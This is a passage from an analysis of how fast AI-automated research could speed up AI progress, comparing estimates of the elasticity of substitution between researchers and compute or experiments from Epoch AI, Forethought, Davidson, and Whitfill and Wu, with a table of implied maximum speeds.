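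The result reverses when near-frontier experiments are counted instead of raw computation. These experiments have become more expensive relative to staff, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments does not increase output.

The table converts all these estimates into maximum speeds, weighting the two inputs equally. Whitfill and Wu don't give maximum speeds, so the last two speeds are calculated from their elasticities.

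| Estimate | Elasticity | Maximum speed, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's manufacturing example | 0.7 | 6 |
| Range of economic estimates that Forethought cites | 0.45 to 0.87 | 2 to 100 |
| Davidson's most likely range | 0.83 to 1 | Above 30 |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw computation | 2.58 | No limit |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | About 0 | About 1 |

The second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is imprecise. At the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, using their larger standard error, the elasticity is about 0.7 and the maximum speed about six. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This implies that each company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, but Davidson's argument depends on that number having fallen. To settle the question,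 researchers would need the companies' own records of how they divide computation between experiments and training.
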